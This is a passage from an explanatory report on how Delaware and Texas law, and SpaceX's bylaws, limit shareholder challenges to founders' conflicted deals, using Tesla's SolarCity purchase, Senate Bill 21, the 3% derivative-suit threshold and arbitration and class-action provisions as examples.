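Directors chosen this way would still depend on managers for forecasts, so they would need their own advisers and the power to block a conflicted deal. With both, they would probably be better than a committee that the founder's board appoints when a deal arises, because they could also examine smaller contracts that never reach a shareholder vote. Musk could vote down any such change to SpaceX's charter, so a legislature or an exchange would have to impose it. Nasdaq competes with the NYSE for large listings and has little reason to be the first to do so.

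## How Delaware courts judge a conflicted deal

A shareholder who thinks a founder's deal was unfair can ask a court to review it. In Delaware, the case goes to the Court of Chancery, where a judge decides company disputes without a jury. Appeals go to the state's Supreme Court. SpaceX and Tesla are now Texas companies, but Delaware law still governs Alphabet, Oracle and OpenAI. It also governed Tesla when it bought SolarCity in 2016, and the lawsuit over that purchase is still the fullest court examination of a deal between two companies with ties to Musk.

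The standard a judge applies can decide a case before anyone looks closely at the price. Under the business judgment rule, the judge usually dismisses the suit before the shareholder's lawyers can demand emails or question directors under oath. If the judge applies entire fairness instead, the suit usually survives, and many defendants settle because they face years of expense and the risk of a very large award. Founders therefore want to know which approvals will qualify a deal for the business judgment rule, and Delaware law on this has changed several times.

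### From Weinberger to Match Group

The modern test comes from *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, which owned 50.5% of UOP, had bought the rest for $21 a share. Two UOP directors who worked for Signal had used UOP's information to calculate that Signal could pay up to $24 and still do well, but did not tell UOP's other directors. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the outside shareholders and explained what a controller has to prove.

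Fair dealing covers who started the deal and when, how the parties structured and negotiated it, what the directors knew, and how directors and shareholders came to approve it. Fair price covers the company's assets, earnings, market value and prospects. Judges weigh the two together, as Justice Karen Valihura (2023) explained in *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, the Delaware Supreme Court's SolarCity decision. A deal may fail the test if the controller manipulated the process, even if an honest appraiser could have reached the same price. This matters for AI companies because their value is so uncertain that almost any price would pass if judges considered price alone.

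*Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994) settled that approval of a conflicted deal by an independent committee, or by an informed majority of outside shareholders, shifts the burden of proof on fairness to the shareholder who is suing. A committee's approval has this effect only if the committee was free to refuse the deal. Alcatel owned 43% of Lynch and wanted to buy the rest. Lynch's committee of independent directors accepted Alcatel's final offer after Alcatel warned that it was ready to take a lower one straight to the shareholders. The court held that the committee had not been free to refuse, so the burden stayed with Alcatel, which later proved that the deal was fair.

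Shifting the burden of proof helped companies only a little, because it decides a case only when the evidence is almost evenly balanced. A company that used both protections got nothing extra for the second, so companies tended to appoint a committee and skip the shareholder vote, which could block the deal.

*Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014) gave controllers a reason to use both a committee and a shareholder vote. Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43% of M&F Worldwide and offered to buy the rest only if a committee and a majority of the outside shareholders approved. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule applies to such a buyout if the controller accepts both conditions from the start. The committee must also be independent, choose its own advisers, have the power to refuse, and negotiate with care. The shareholders must be well informed and free from coercion.

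That left open whether other deals with a controller needed both protections. The Match Group case arose from the 2020 separation of the dating company Match from IAC, its majority owner. The defendants argued that one protection was enough because the separation was not a buyout. The Supreme Court disagreed in April 2024. According to Dechert's *In Long-Awaited Match Decision, Delaware Supreme Court Expands MFW Requirements* (2024), both are necessary whenever a controller is on both sides of a deal and gets something the other shareholders don't. Every member of the committee must also be independent, and one member of Match's committee had been IAC's finance chief.

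Jones Day's *Match.com's Divorce* (2024) explains that the court adopted the rule because of the danger of self-dealing by controllers, which is no smaller in a supply contract than in a buyout. But the rule was awkward for routine business. An AI company that leased computers from its founder's other company could get the gentler standard only by holding a shareholder vote on the lease, which companies almost never do.

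### Tesla's purchase of SolarCity

SolarCity installed solar panels and lent customers the money to pay for them. Two of Musk's cousins had founded the company and ran it, and Musk was its chairman. He owned about 22% of Tesla and 21.9% of SolarCity.

By the earlier formula, an overpayment would have changed the value of his shares very little because his stakes were nearly equal. But he had other reasons to want the deal. SpaceX had bought $255 million of SolarCity's bonds in the year to March 2016 and could have lost money if SolarCity failed. Its failure would also have hurt his family and perhaps his reputation with investors.

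SolarCity was short of cash in 2016. Its lenders required it to keep an average of about $116 million on hand, and by the end of June it had $145.7 million. In February, after an emergency meeting about the shortage, Musk and his cousin Lyndon Rive discussed selling SolarCity to Tesla. Musk proposed the deal to Tesla's board that month and again in March. The board declined both times because Tesla was struggling to produce its Model X car, but agreed at the end of May to pursue the idea.

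Tesla's board never appointed a special committee, "for reasons unexplained," as the trial judge put it. Musk and Antonio Gracias, who was also a SolarCity director, did not vote on the deal but could attend some of the discussions. Robyn Denholm, the only Tesla director whose independence the shareholders who sued did not contest, led the negotiations. The deal also required a majority of the votes from disinterested Tesla shareholders.

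Tesla first offered 0.122 to 0.131 of a Tesla share for each SolarCity share. When it announced the offer on June 21, Tesla's market value fell by $3.07 billion, more than SolarCity was worth. In July, Tesla's bank, Evercore, discovered how close SolarCity was to breaching its loan terms and advised a lower offer. The companies settled on 0.110. At the closing price, Tesla issued roughly $225 million to $390 million less in stock than it would have under the first offer.

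About 85% of the votes cast were in favor, and the deal closed in November 2016 at a value of about $2.1 billion.

### Why Musk won

Shareholders had already sued, and every director except Musk settled in 2020 for a total of $60 million, which insurers paid. Musk went to trial in 2021 facing a claim for as much as $13 billion, according to McGuireWoods' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Tesla’s 2016 Acquisition of SolarCity Under Entire Fairness* (2023). The judge, Joseph Slights, applied the entire fairness standard without deciding whether Musk controlled Tesla.

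Slights found eleven flaws in the process, nearly all of which involved Musk. Musk had talked to SolarCity's managers without telling Tesla's board. He had helped choose Tesla's law firm, pushed for a higher price than Evercore recommended, and often talked to Evercore's bankers. Evercore told him before it told the board that it wanted to cut the offer. His brother Kimbal, a SolarCity shareholder, took part in the board's meetings and voted. The judge attributed most of these flaws to Musk's "apparent inability to acknowledge his clear conflict of interest".

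He still found that Tesla's board had acted independently. It had made Musk wait, refused his request for an emergency loan to SolarCity, and insisted on the right to abandon the deal if SolarCity breached its loan terms. He gave particular weight to Denholm, who had spent hundreds of hours on the deal and whom he called "an extraordinarily credible witness".

On price, the shareholders relied entirely on the argument that SolarCity was insolvent and therefore worth nothing. Their valuation expert had prepared other estimates, but when the judge questioned him, he said he did not believe in any of them. Slights found that SolarCity was solvent and valuable. The price was within or below all seven of the ranges Evercore had calculated. By the time of trial, Tesla had received about $1 billion from SolarCity's existing customers and expected at least $2 billion more. It had also forecast that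 combining the businesses would save $150 million a year.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision in June 2023, though it found one error. Slights had compared the $20.35 Tesla paid with SolarCity's share price of $21.19 on June 21 and concluded that Tesla had paid no premium. But investors in June did not know what Evercore later discovered about SolarCity's cash, so the June price was probably too high. The court thought the rest of the evidence was strong enough to support the decision.

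The ruling is weaker support for the price than it first appears. The shareholders asked the judge to choose between the price Tesla paid and a value of zero, so he never had to consider a credible argument that Tesla had overpaid by, say, $400 million.

Law professors warned the Delaware Supreme Court that a victory for Musk would give other boards less reason to appoint committees. The court replied that Tesla's decision not to appoint one had already hurt Musk by exposing him to a long trial under the strictest standard. The professors still had a point, because Musk paid no damages. The court also put off deciding whether someone with only 22% of the votes could be a controlling shareholder. In 2024, a judge ruled in the case about Musk's Tesla pay that such a person could be.

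### What Senate Bill 21 changed

Delaware's legislature rewrote the rules in March 2025. It did so partly to win back companies that were thinking of leaving because of recent court decisions, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). Senate Bill 21, or the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), now counts someone as a controlling shareholder only if that person

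- has a majority of the votes for electing directors,
- has the right to choose a majority of the board, or
- has at least a third of the votes and enough authority over the company's management to have the same power as a majority holder.

Judges previously looked at a person's actual influence and set no minimum share of the votes. Larry Ellison has 41% of Oracle's votes, which is above the new minimum, so whether he counts as a controller would depend on how much authority he has over the business. He had only 28% when Oracle bought NetSuite, so under the new law the court would not have needed a trial to decide whether he controlled that deal. Alphabet's founders each have about a quarter of the votes, so they now count as controllers only if they have an agreement or understanding to act together.

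The law also creates a safe harbor for most deals with a controller, which requires only one of two protections. The first is approval by a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found to be disinterested. The committee must have the power to negotiate and reject the deal, and a majority of its disinterested directors must approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts. The second is to make the deal conditional on an informed and uncoerced vote of disinterested shareholders.

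Both routes are easier than they were under *Match*. A committee's approval can stand even if one of its members turns out to have a conflict. The company can add the shareholder vote late in the negotiations, as long as it does so before asking shareholders to approve the deal. Only votes cast count, so unvoted shares no longer count against the deal.

The legislature kept requiring both protections for going-private deals, in which a controller typically buys out a listed company's other shareholders. When one of a founder's companies buys another, the buyer's outside shareholders keep their shares, so one protection is enough on the buyer's side.

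| Approvals the deal had | After *Lynch* (1994) | After *Match* (2024) | Most deals since March 2025 | Going-private deals since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Defendants must prove fairness | Defendants must prove fairness | Deal must be fair | Deal must be fair |
| Committee or vote | Shareholder must prove unfairness | Shareholder must prove unfairness | Protected | Deal must be fair |
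| Both | Shareholder must prove unfairness | Business judgment rule | Protected | Protected |

"Protected" means a court cannot award damages or other relief against the directors, officers or controller for a breach of duty. A shareholder can still sue someone who knowingly helped directors breach their duties, or argue that the approval violated the company's charter.

The law also makes it harder to start a suit by limiting which company records shareholders can inspect beforehand. They can now mostly get only formal documents, such as minutes and board presentations. They normally couldn't get messages like the ones Marc Andreessen sent Mark Zuckerberg during Facebook's negotiations until their suit had survived a motion to dismiss.

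Similar rules apply to directors and officers who are not controllers, and would cover Sam Altman at OpenAI. If OpenAI signed another contract with Helion, approval by disinterested directors could protect the deal, but only if they knew the material facts about Altman's interest and any role he had in proposing or negotiating it. The deal would lose that protection if he hid his recommendation of Helion from the board, but not necessarily if he followed his habit of recommending a company first and recusing himself later.

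### Rutledge v. Clearway and the first cases

A shareholder of Clearway Energy, a power company, soon challenged the law. He claimed that Clearway had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset linked to a wind project in Idaho, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*. He also argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to remedy such deals. Delaware's constitution protects that court's traditional powers, and a court had ruled in 1951 that the legislature could not reduce them.

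The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on February 27, 2026. According to Cooley, the court distinguished the earlier decision because that one involved moving a type of case to a different court, whereas the Court of Chancery would still hear suits like this one. The distinction may matter little to a shareholder who can sue but cannot get a remedy. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) notes that the court pointed to an earlier restriction on remedies, a law that lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness.

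The court also allowed the law to apply to deals made before it passed, unless a suit was already pending on February 17, 2025, the day the bill was introduced. It ruled that the legislature had the power to make these changes but did not decide whether they were wise.

Two decisions have since begun to show how the law works. In June 2026, Judge Lori Will dismissed part of a suit over a financial company's pay decisions, including a $50 million stock grant to its founder and chairman. She applied the new presumption that directors are disinterested, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption To Demand* (2026).

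*Dodiya v. Franklin*, decided that August, was the first case about whether a deal qualified for the safe harbor. Whole Earth Brands, a food company, had sold itself for $4.875 a share to a company controlled by the investor Martin Franklin. According to LAW.co's *Seetal Dodiya v. Michael E. Franklin* (2026), the judge found that, on the facts the shareholder alleged, the board had been grossly negligent and the shareholders had not been fully informed when they voted. Neither the board's approval nor the shareholders' vote could protect the deal at that stage.

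Under the decision, a board cannot qualify for the safe harbor just by holding the required votes. The court interpreted the rules for directors' conflicts, but the rules for controllers use the same words about good faith and gross negligence, so its reasoning should apply to them too. However, Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) calls the facts "egregious", and a judge may be more forgiving of a board that was merely passive.

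Even in this case, the judge dismissed the claims against the five outside directors because the company's charter shielded them from damages for negligence, as Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* explains. Only the chief executive and the executive chairman, whom the suit accused of disloyalty, remained as defendants.

### SolarCity under the new rules

If Senate Bill 21 had been in force when Tesla bought SolarCity, Musk's 22% of the votes would have been too small to make him a controlling shareholder, regardless of his influence, so the deal would have fallen under the rules for directors' conflicts.

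The board's approval might not have been enough to protect the deal. If most directors have a conflict, those rules require a committee of at least two disinterested directors, and Tesla had no committee. Three of its seven directors would have been hard to defend as disinterested: Musk, his brother, and Brad Buss, a former SolarCity finance chief who did not meet Nasdaq's independence test. So Tesla would have needed all four of the others to qualify as disinterested.

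Denholm clearly did, but Gracias sat on SolarCity's board and Ira Ehrenpreis's venture fund owned SolarCity shares. Steve Jurvetson personally owned 417,000 shares, worth about $8.5 million at closing, though he testified that his wealth could change by that much in a day. The law's presumption might have protected all of these directors, but if a shareholder overcame it for just one, the board's approval would not have been enough without a committee. The directors also had to know the material facts, and Musk had not told them about some of his conversations with SolarCity.

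The shareholder vote would probably have protected the deal anyway. Of Tesla's 25 largest institutional holders, 17 also owned SolarCity shares, and five of those had larger stakes in SolarCity than in Tesla, so a judge might not have counted all of them as disinterested. But with about 85% of the votes in favor and 15% against, a judge would have had to exclude more than four-fifths of the votes in favor to change the result.

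In 2018, the defendants asked Slights to dismiss the suit because of this vote. He called it "a close call" but refused, because it was plausible that Musk controlled Tesla. Senate Bill 21 would have removed that reason. The shareholders would have had to argue instead that Tesla had not told them enough before they voted.

The shareholders might have had a case, because Tesla had not disclosed Musk's frequent calls with Evercore. Slights later said that this omission may well have been material, though he ultimately found that shareholders had known the important facts about the deal. But shareholders probably learned about many of the calls from evidence produced in the lawsuit. If Slights had dismissed the suit in 2018, people outside the companies might never have heard of the calls.

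Musk would still have won, but perhaps without a trial, and the other directors' insurers might not have paid $60 million. The public would also know much less about how he behaved.

This analysis assumes that the one-third floor applies outside the law's safe harbors. Some law professors have argued that the law defines controllers only for those safe harbors, so a person with fewer votes could still owe a controller's duties under the older cases. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls this claim "jaw-dropping". The law's wording seems to support applying the floor more broadly, since it provides that "no person shall be deemed a controlling stockholder" without meeting the definition.

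### The argument over the law

Supporters of Senate Bill 21 wanted predictability. Under the older cases, a founder with a fifth of the votes might learn only after years of litigation whether he had been a controller. The National Law Review described this as "scope creep", and the consequences were severe because courts usually applied the entire fairness standard once they found control. The bill set a floor of one-third of the votes, which companies can plan around. It also lets a committee approve an ordinary contract with a founder's other business without a shareholder vote.

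Strict rules can also stop good deals. *What Europe Can Learn from the Law Economics of Delaware SB 21* (2026) distinguishes controllers who use their power to pursue a vision from those who use it to take value from other shareholders, and lawsuits impose costs on both. A founder may abandon a contract that would earn his companies $500 million if he expects it to lead to years in court. But a lenient law can hurt honest founders too, if investors respond by paying less for shares in every controlled company.

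The fear that companies would leave Delaware is harder to assess. Tesla left after the ruling on Musk's pay, and some other companies with controlling shareholders proposed to follow. But Pomerantz's *Dexit Averted?* reports that a panel of lawyers and academics agreed the predicted wave of departures had not come. The law may have prevented it, or it may never have been coming. Delaware also collects a large part of its budget from the companies that incorporate there, so its legislators have a reason to please the people who choose where a company incorporates. Founders often have more say in that choice than outside shareholders do.

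Critics of the bill called it the "billionaire's bill". Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reported that lawyers from firms representing Meta, Musk and Tesla attended meetings in Delaware in February 2025, the month the bill appeared. Its sponsors bypassed the state bar committee that normally drafts such changes, and Cohen Milstein's *DE Law Making It Harder to Challenge Certain Corporate Deals Could Undermine* warned that this could make the law less stable. Lee Rudy wrote in *Delaware Legislature Guts Legal Protections For Public Stockholders of Controlled Corporations* that the bill "solves a made-up problem that needed no fixing". Rudy had represented Tesla's shareholders in the SolarCity case, and his firm earns its fees from such suits, while many of the law firms that praised the bill advise the companies it protects.

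Share prices are a less partisan test, but two studies of them reached different results. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere. When the bill was announced, the Delaware companies lost about 1.4% relative to the others. The losses were concentrated in companies with large shareholders or more than one class of shares, where weaker shareholder protection should matter most.

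CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) compared average returns for S&P 500 companies from the bill's introduction to its signing, and found similar returns for Delaware companies and the others. But most companies in that index have no controlling shareholder, so the average could easily hide a loss at the few that do. The comparison also covers more than five weeks when tariff news was moving the whole market, which would make a difference of 1% or 2% hard to detect.

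Khoo and Tallarita's result is therefore more informative about founder-controlled companies. But it is an estimate from a short period, and differences between Delaware companies and others, such as industry, may have affected share prices that week. It also measures what investors expected to lose, not what any controller has since taken.

Restrepo's study, however, suggests that requiring both protections did little for outside shareholders in buyouts. If so, dropping one of them from other deals may do shareholders little harm. That would not justify the one-third floor, which can leave a founder like Musk at Tesla outside the rules for controllers. Even the 25% of Tesla's votes that he once asked for is well short of a third.

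## How Texas law and company bylaws limit shareholder suits

SpaceX and Tesla have left Delaware for Texas, where shareholders who object to a founder's deal may never get to argue that it was unfair. Texas rewrote its company law in May 2025, two months after Delaware passed Senate Bill 21. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Texas, Delaware, and the New Controller Primacy* (2025), legislators took up the changes within months of Tesla's arrival, and these addressed some of Musk's complaints about Delaware. Some of the new rules apply to every listed Texas company, and others apply only to companies that adopt them. SpaceX adopted the main optional ones in its bylaws, the internal rules that its board can change without a shareholder vote.

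Suppose a retired teacher bought 1,000 SpaceX shares in the offering for $135,000. SpaceX then signs a fourth equipment lease with Valor, director Antonio Gracias's firm, and she believes SpaceX is overpaying by $1 billion. Her part of that loss would be about $76. No lawyer would take a case that small, so she would want to bring a derivative suit to recover the full $1 billion for the company.

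### Evidence and the 3% threshold

A shareholder who wants to sue over a related-party deal needs evidence first. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025), she can ask to inspect the company's records for a proper purpose if she has owned shares for six months or owns 5% of the company. Those records exclude emails and text messages unless the message itself carried out a company action. A listed company can also refuse if it reasonably decides that the request relates to a suit she is expected to bring. She might see the minutes of the meeting that approved a related-party lease, but not a message explaining why nobody asked for a competing offer.

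To sue on the company's behalf, she needs 3% of its outstanding shares. That stake was 392 million shares, which SpaceX valued at about $53 billion at the offering price. The extra shares that the underwriters bought raise the threshold to about 395 million, so 395,000 shareholders like her would have to combine their shares to meet it.

The threshold calculation includes Musk's shares, so a shareholder needs about 5.6% of the shares other people own to sue. It also includes the 1.3 billion shares he has not yet earned, which add about $5 billion to the required stake.

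The law treats shareholders who agree to act together as one shareholder, so large funds could combine their holdings to reach the 3% needed to sue. Tully wrote that only Musk would likely own enough to sue, but funds linked to Valor held nearly 4% of the company at the time of the offering. Those funds are unlikely to sue over a Valor lease. Big index fund managers could also help reach 3%, though they seldom sue the companies they invest in.

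In Texas, claims that a listed company's directors breached their duties generally have to be derivative, according to the National Law Review, while some other states let shareholders bring certain claims of this kind directly, as a class action. The ownership threshold therefore blocks more suits in Texas than it would in those states. Tesla adopted the same 3% threshold in May 2025. A 3% stake was worth about $49 billion at Tesla's market value when the merger talks ended.

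One federal court in Texas has upheld the rule. In April 2025, a holder of 100 shares in Southwest Airlines complained to its board about the end of free checked bags. The new law then took effect, and the board added a minimum shareholding for derivative suits to the company's bylaws. The court permanently dismissed the shareholder's suit in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims*.

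The ruling allowed a board to set the threshold after a shareholder had already complained, which is harder to defend than a limit that investors knew about when they bought. But the decision came from one federal trial court, which Texas state courts don't have to follow. The case also concerned an ordinary business decision, not a founder's conflict of interest. SpaceX warns investors that its own threshold could face further challenges.

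### What a shareholder has to prove

Suppose several pension funds join the teacher and together they own 3%. SpaceX's independent directors can examine her complaint and decide the suit should not continue. The company can ask a court to confirm that those directors are independent. The court normally has to hold a hearing within 45 days and rule within 75, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). If the court finds them independent, she can reopen the question only with evidence it has not seen.

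SpaceX could also get such a ruling before it signed a deal. Its board can appoint a committee to review deals with Musk, including deals not yet planned, and ask a court to declare the members independent. The company proposes a lawyer to represent the other shareholders, who can object, and the court chooses the lawyer.

This process has an advantage over Delaware's usual approach because a judge can hear evidence about directors' friendships while the board still has time to replace someone. But shareholders would have to question the directors before knowing which deal the committee would review. A director with no stake in Tesla might have a large one in another of Musk's companies.

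The hardest part is proving that someone did wrong. Texas courts must presume that directors and officers acted in good faith, informed themselves, tried to further the company's interests, and obeyed the law and the company's own rules. The shareholder has to rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove a breach of duty. She must also prove that the breach involved one of the following:

- fraud
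- intentional misconduct
- an act beyond the company's powers
- a knowing violation of law

She has to describe the misconduct in detail in her complaint, usually before she has seen the emails that might reveal it.

The Texas Legislature extended these presumptions to conflicted deals by adding a clause that covers the duty of loyalty in "transactions with interested persons". Texas courts previously reviewed such deals under a standard "more akin to entire fairness", according to a commentary that John Jenkins summarized on DealLawyers.com. Another provision protects an interested director even if no disinterested director or shareholder approved the deal. Delaware's safe harbors require such approval.

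If SpaceX's directors approved the lease without checking any other price, they might have been careless and the price might have been unfair, but the teacher would probably still lose. She would need evidence, such as a message, that they knew the price was too high and agreed to it as a favor to Gracias.

In the SolarCity case, the Delaware judge blamed most of the flaws in the deal on Musk's failure to recognize his own conflict. Someone who fails to do so may behave badly without intending any misconduct, so under the Texas rules Musk might have won without having to prove that the price was fair.

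### Musk as controlling shareholder

Musk is a director, an officer and the controlling shareholder of SpaceX. The Texas presumptions protect a director or officer for acts "in the person's capacity as a director or officer". SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation of Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, limits personal liability for the same two roles, and neither the presumptions nor this limit mentions controlling shareholders.

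If Musk negotiated the Valor lease as chief executive, both protections would apply. But if he threatened to vote out any director who opposed the lease, the teacher could argue that neither protection applied because he was acting as a shareholder.

That argument might fail. She would have to show that Texas law imposes a duty on him as a shareholder, and Texas courts have been more reluctant than Delaware's to impose one. In *Ritchie v. Rupe* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court refused to recognize a general claim for oppression of minority shareholders. She would still need 3% of the shares, because the threshold applies to a derivative suit against any defendant.

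The commentary Jenkins summarized concludes that Texas's older, stricter review "would not apply to a controller transaction" at a listed company. That conclusion goes further than the statute's wording, which protects only directors and officers. The Southwest ruling does not settle whether the protection extends to controllers, because the case did not involve a controlling shareholder.

Nevada, where xAI was incorporated, has long protected directors and officers from liability unless a breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. In 2025 it also limited a controlling shareholder's duty to, roughly, not pressuring directors into breaching theirs. Nevada has no 3% threshold. The sponsor of the Texas bill said advisers often cited Nevada's more developed law as a reason to hesitate about Texas, and he wanted to change that.

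### Opportunities that Musk can take elsewhere

The teacher might instead complain that Musk gave Tesla a promising robotics project that SpaceX could have taken on. SpaceX's charter gives up the company's claim to any opportunity that reaches a director or one of his affiliates, unless it reaches him "expressly and solely" in his role at SpaceX. This waiver also covers opportunities that a director "created or developed" himself.

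People who offer a business opportunity to someone who runs several companies seldom approach him solely as the head of one of them. If a supplier offered Musk a chip that would suit both SpaceX and Tesla, he could probably give it to Tesla without breaching any duty to SpaceX. A SpaceX shareholder would then have no claim over that choice, however many shares she owned.

Such waivers make sense for outside investors who sit on several boards, because they might refuse to join another if every new idea could lead to a lawsuit. But SpaceX's waiver also covers its chief executive, whose ideas are a large part of what its shareholders are paying for.

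### Which court hears the case

SpaceX's *Amended and Restated Bylaws of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026) set out where shareholders can sue. The rules cover derivative suits, disputes about how the company is run, and claims under state or federal securities law. They apply to claims against the company, its directors and officers, and anyone who controls it, in this order:

1. The case goes to the Eleventh Division of the Texas Business Court, unless SpaceX agrees in writing to another court.
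2. If a court rules that the Business Court's exclusive role does not extend to the dispute, and nobody can appeal that ruling any further, the case goes to arbitration in Houston. In arbitration, private decision-makers replace a judge.
3. If a court finally rules that SpaceX cannot require arbitration, the case goes to the federal court in Houston.
4. If that court has no jurisdiction, the case goes to the state district courts of Harris County, which includes Houston.

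Tully was therefore wrong to report that all shareholder claims must go to arbitration. Unless SpaceX consents, a shareholder can't start an arbitration until another court has made a final decision not to transfer the case to the Business Court. The teacher's suit over the lease would begin in the Business Court and almost certainly stay there.

The Business Court began hearing cases only in 2024. Lawyers disagree about whether it will favor executives, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits’ Orbit So Easily* (2026). Delaware courts can block an action that is legal but inequitable, while Texas is building its company law more around statutes, according to Texas Lawbook. A judge who follows the 2025 law closely may have little room to help a shareholder even if the deal looks unfair.

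Arbitration is most likely for claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal law against misleading investors. The act allows only federal courts to hear these claims. SpaceX argues that the Business Court can hear them anyway but admits that its position is untested. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor, argues in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that the company's lawyers designed the rules to look like an ordinary choice of court but send these claims to arbitration. He expects claims about the offering documents, which come under a different federal law, to stay in the Business Court.

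Arbitration under SpaceX's bylaws would be a lot like a trial. The arbitrators must follow the Texas rules of evidence and give written reasons, and a court can overturn their decision for a serious legal error. The bylaws therefore provide for appellate review, although a class action lawyer told Tully that arbitration removes it. This provision may not be enforceable, however. Manesh points out that federal arbitration law does not let the parties agree to this much court review, while Texas law does, and it is unclear which would apply.

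### Suing alone

The 3% threshold applies when a shareholder sues to recover the company's losses. If SpaceX misled investors about the lease, those who bought shares as a result could sue for their own losses, however few shares they owned. Suppose the teacher had bought her shares after a misleading statement, and they fell by $5 each when the truth came out. She would have lost $5,000. Normally she could join a class action, in which one case covers thousands of investors and the lawyers take their fees from the total recovered.

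SpaceX's bylaws ban class actions in arbitration and in every court they list. Shareholders can't combine their separate cases either, although SpaceX can ask to combine them. Shareholders also give up the right to a jury. SpaceX warns that pursuing a small claim could cost more than the shareholder might recover. The ban does the most harm to small investors, since a pension fund that lost $50 million could still afford to sue alone.

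The class action ban might not survive a challenge. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law blog, found very few cases about bans that apply outside arbitration, and the courts in those cases disagreed. Manesh thinks federal arbitration law would protect the ban in arbitration, but that the ban is more vulnerable in the Business Court.

Lawyers told Law360 that SpaceX might face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. The bylaws are meant to prevent this. If more than three similar claims arrive within three years, all but the first must wait, and the shareholders must share the arbitration fees with the company. But the first result does not bind the other shareholders, whereas a class action would let SpaceX settle with nearly all of them at once.

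The SEC can still bring its own cases, because the bylaws cover only disputes with shareholders.

### The SEC's policy on arbitration

SpaceX could not easily have included an arbitration clause a few years earlier. A company normally asks the SEC to let its offering documents take effect on a chosen date so that it can start selling shares, but SEC staff used to refuse such requests from companies that required shareholders to arbitrate. One lawyer recalled in Consumer Finance Monitor that, about thirty years ago, the staff made one of his clients remove such a clause.

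The SEC reversed this policy on September 17, 2025. It reasoned that federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and that its job was to make sure companies disclosed them. It did not decide whether any particular clause was valid. According to the National Law Review, SEC chairman Paul Atkins later described the change as "among the first steps" in his effort to "make IPOs great again".

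Only one company, from Texas like SpaceX, had adopted a mandatory arbitration clause by May 2026, according to *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). SpaceX adopted one in June. Delaware bars its companies from requiring arbitration of internal disputes, such as a claim that directors breached their duties, but the article's title reflects the view that they can require it for federal securities claims. OpenAI, a Delaware company, could therefore copy only part of SpaceX's system. Manesh expects the offerings of OpenAI and Anthropic to show whether other companies want to adopt a similar one.

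### Asking for a vote instead

A shareholder who can't sue might instead propose a vote, for example on requiring rival bids before SpaceX signs another lease with a director's firm. But another 2025 provision of Texas law lets listed companies restrict such proposals, and SpaceX adopted it.

SpaceX told investors before the offering that anyone making a proposal would need 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion. Under the bylaws it adopted on June 15, a shareholder can qualify with either 3% or with $1 million of stock, about 7,400 shares at the offering price. Most pension funds could meet the lower threshold, but the teacher could not. The shareholder must have held the shares for at least six months and must keep them through the meeting.

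A shareholder who submits a proposal must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Since Musk has about 82%, she cannot meet this requirement without asking him, and his votes would decide the result. The ownership and solicitation requirements do not apply to director nominations, but Musk's votes decide those elections too.

A proposal with no chance of passing could still be useful, because it would show what outside shareholders thought of the leases. Tesla's shareholders were able to express a view on investing in xAI because one of them proposed a vote.

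### The pension funds' letter and the reply

CalPERS and the New York comptrollers, who together oversee more than $1 trillion, wrote to Musk and two of his senior executives on May 13, 2026. SpaceX had not yet published its plans, so they relied on press reports. According to Tully, they warned that mandatory arbitration would remove "the lawsuit structure essential to remedying widespread harms" and called it "a meaningful diminution of legal rights ordinarily attached to a public security".

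The letter overemphasized arbitration, which is only a fallback in the bylaws. But its main concern was justified, because the ban on class actions applies wherever a shareholder sues.

Supporters reply that these rules deter meritless suits. The sponsor of the Texas law said it would shield directors from "frivolous suits" and set fair thresholds. Supporters of arbitration argue that companies often settle weak class actions because they can't predict what a jury will do. These concerns are reasonable, because shareholders ultimately pay for a company's legal defense. Someone with a tiny holding, such as the man who owned nine Tesla shares when he challenged Musk's 2018 pay, can impose millions of dollars in costs on everyone else.

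But he won at trial, and the appeal did not overturn the judge's findings about Tesla's board. The size of a shareholder's holding doesn't show whether his complaint is valid.

Texas has more precise ways to discourage weak suits. Under the 2025 law, extra disclosures to shareholders also do not count as a substantial benefit when a court decides whether the company should pay a shareholder's legal costs. This makes it less profitable to sue only for more disclosure. A minimum holding of $1 million, like the one for proposals, would have excluded the man with nine shares but still allowed most pension funds to sue.

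A 3% threshold is much less restrictive at a smaller company. At a company worth $2 billion, a shareholder needs $60 million of stock, which many funds could own. At SpaceX, the same percentage excludes nearly every outside shareholder acting alone, even one with strong evidence of fraud.

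## What shareholders can recover in court

A shareholder who proves in court that a founder's deal was unfair can still recover almost nothing. One Tesla shareholder won a trial over Elon Musk's 2018 pay award, but the appeal left him with $1 in damages. The result depends heavily on which remedy the shareholder asks for, how long the case takes, and whether the claim belongs to the shareholder or to the company.

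### Who receives the money

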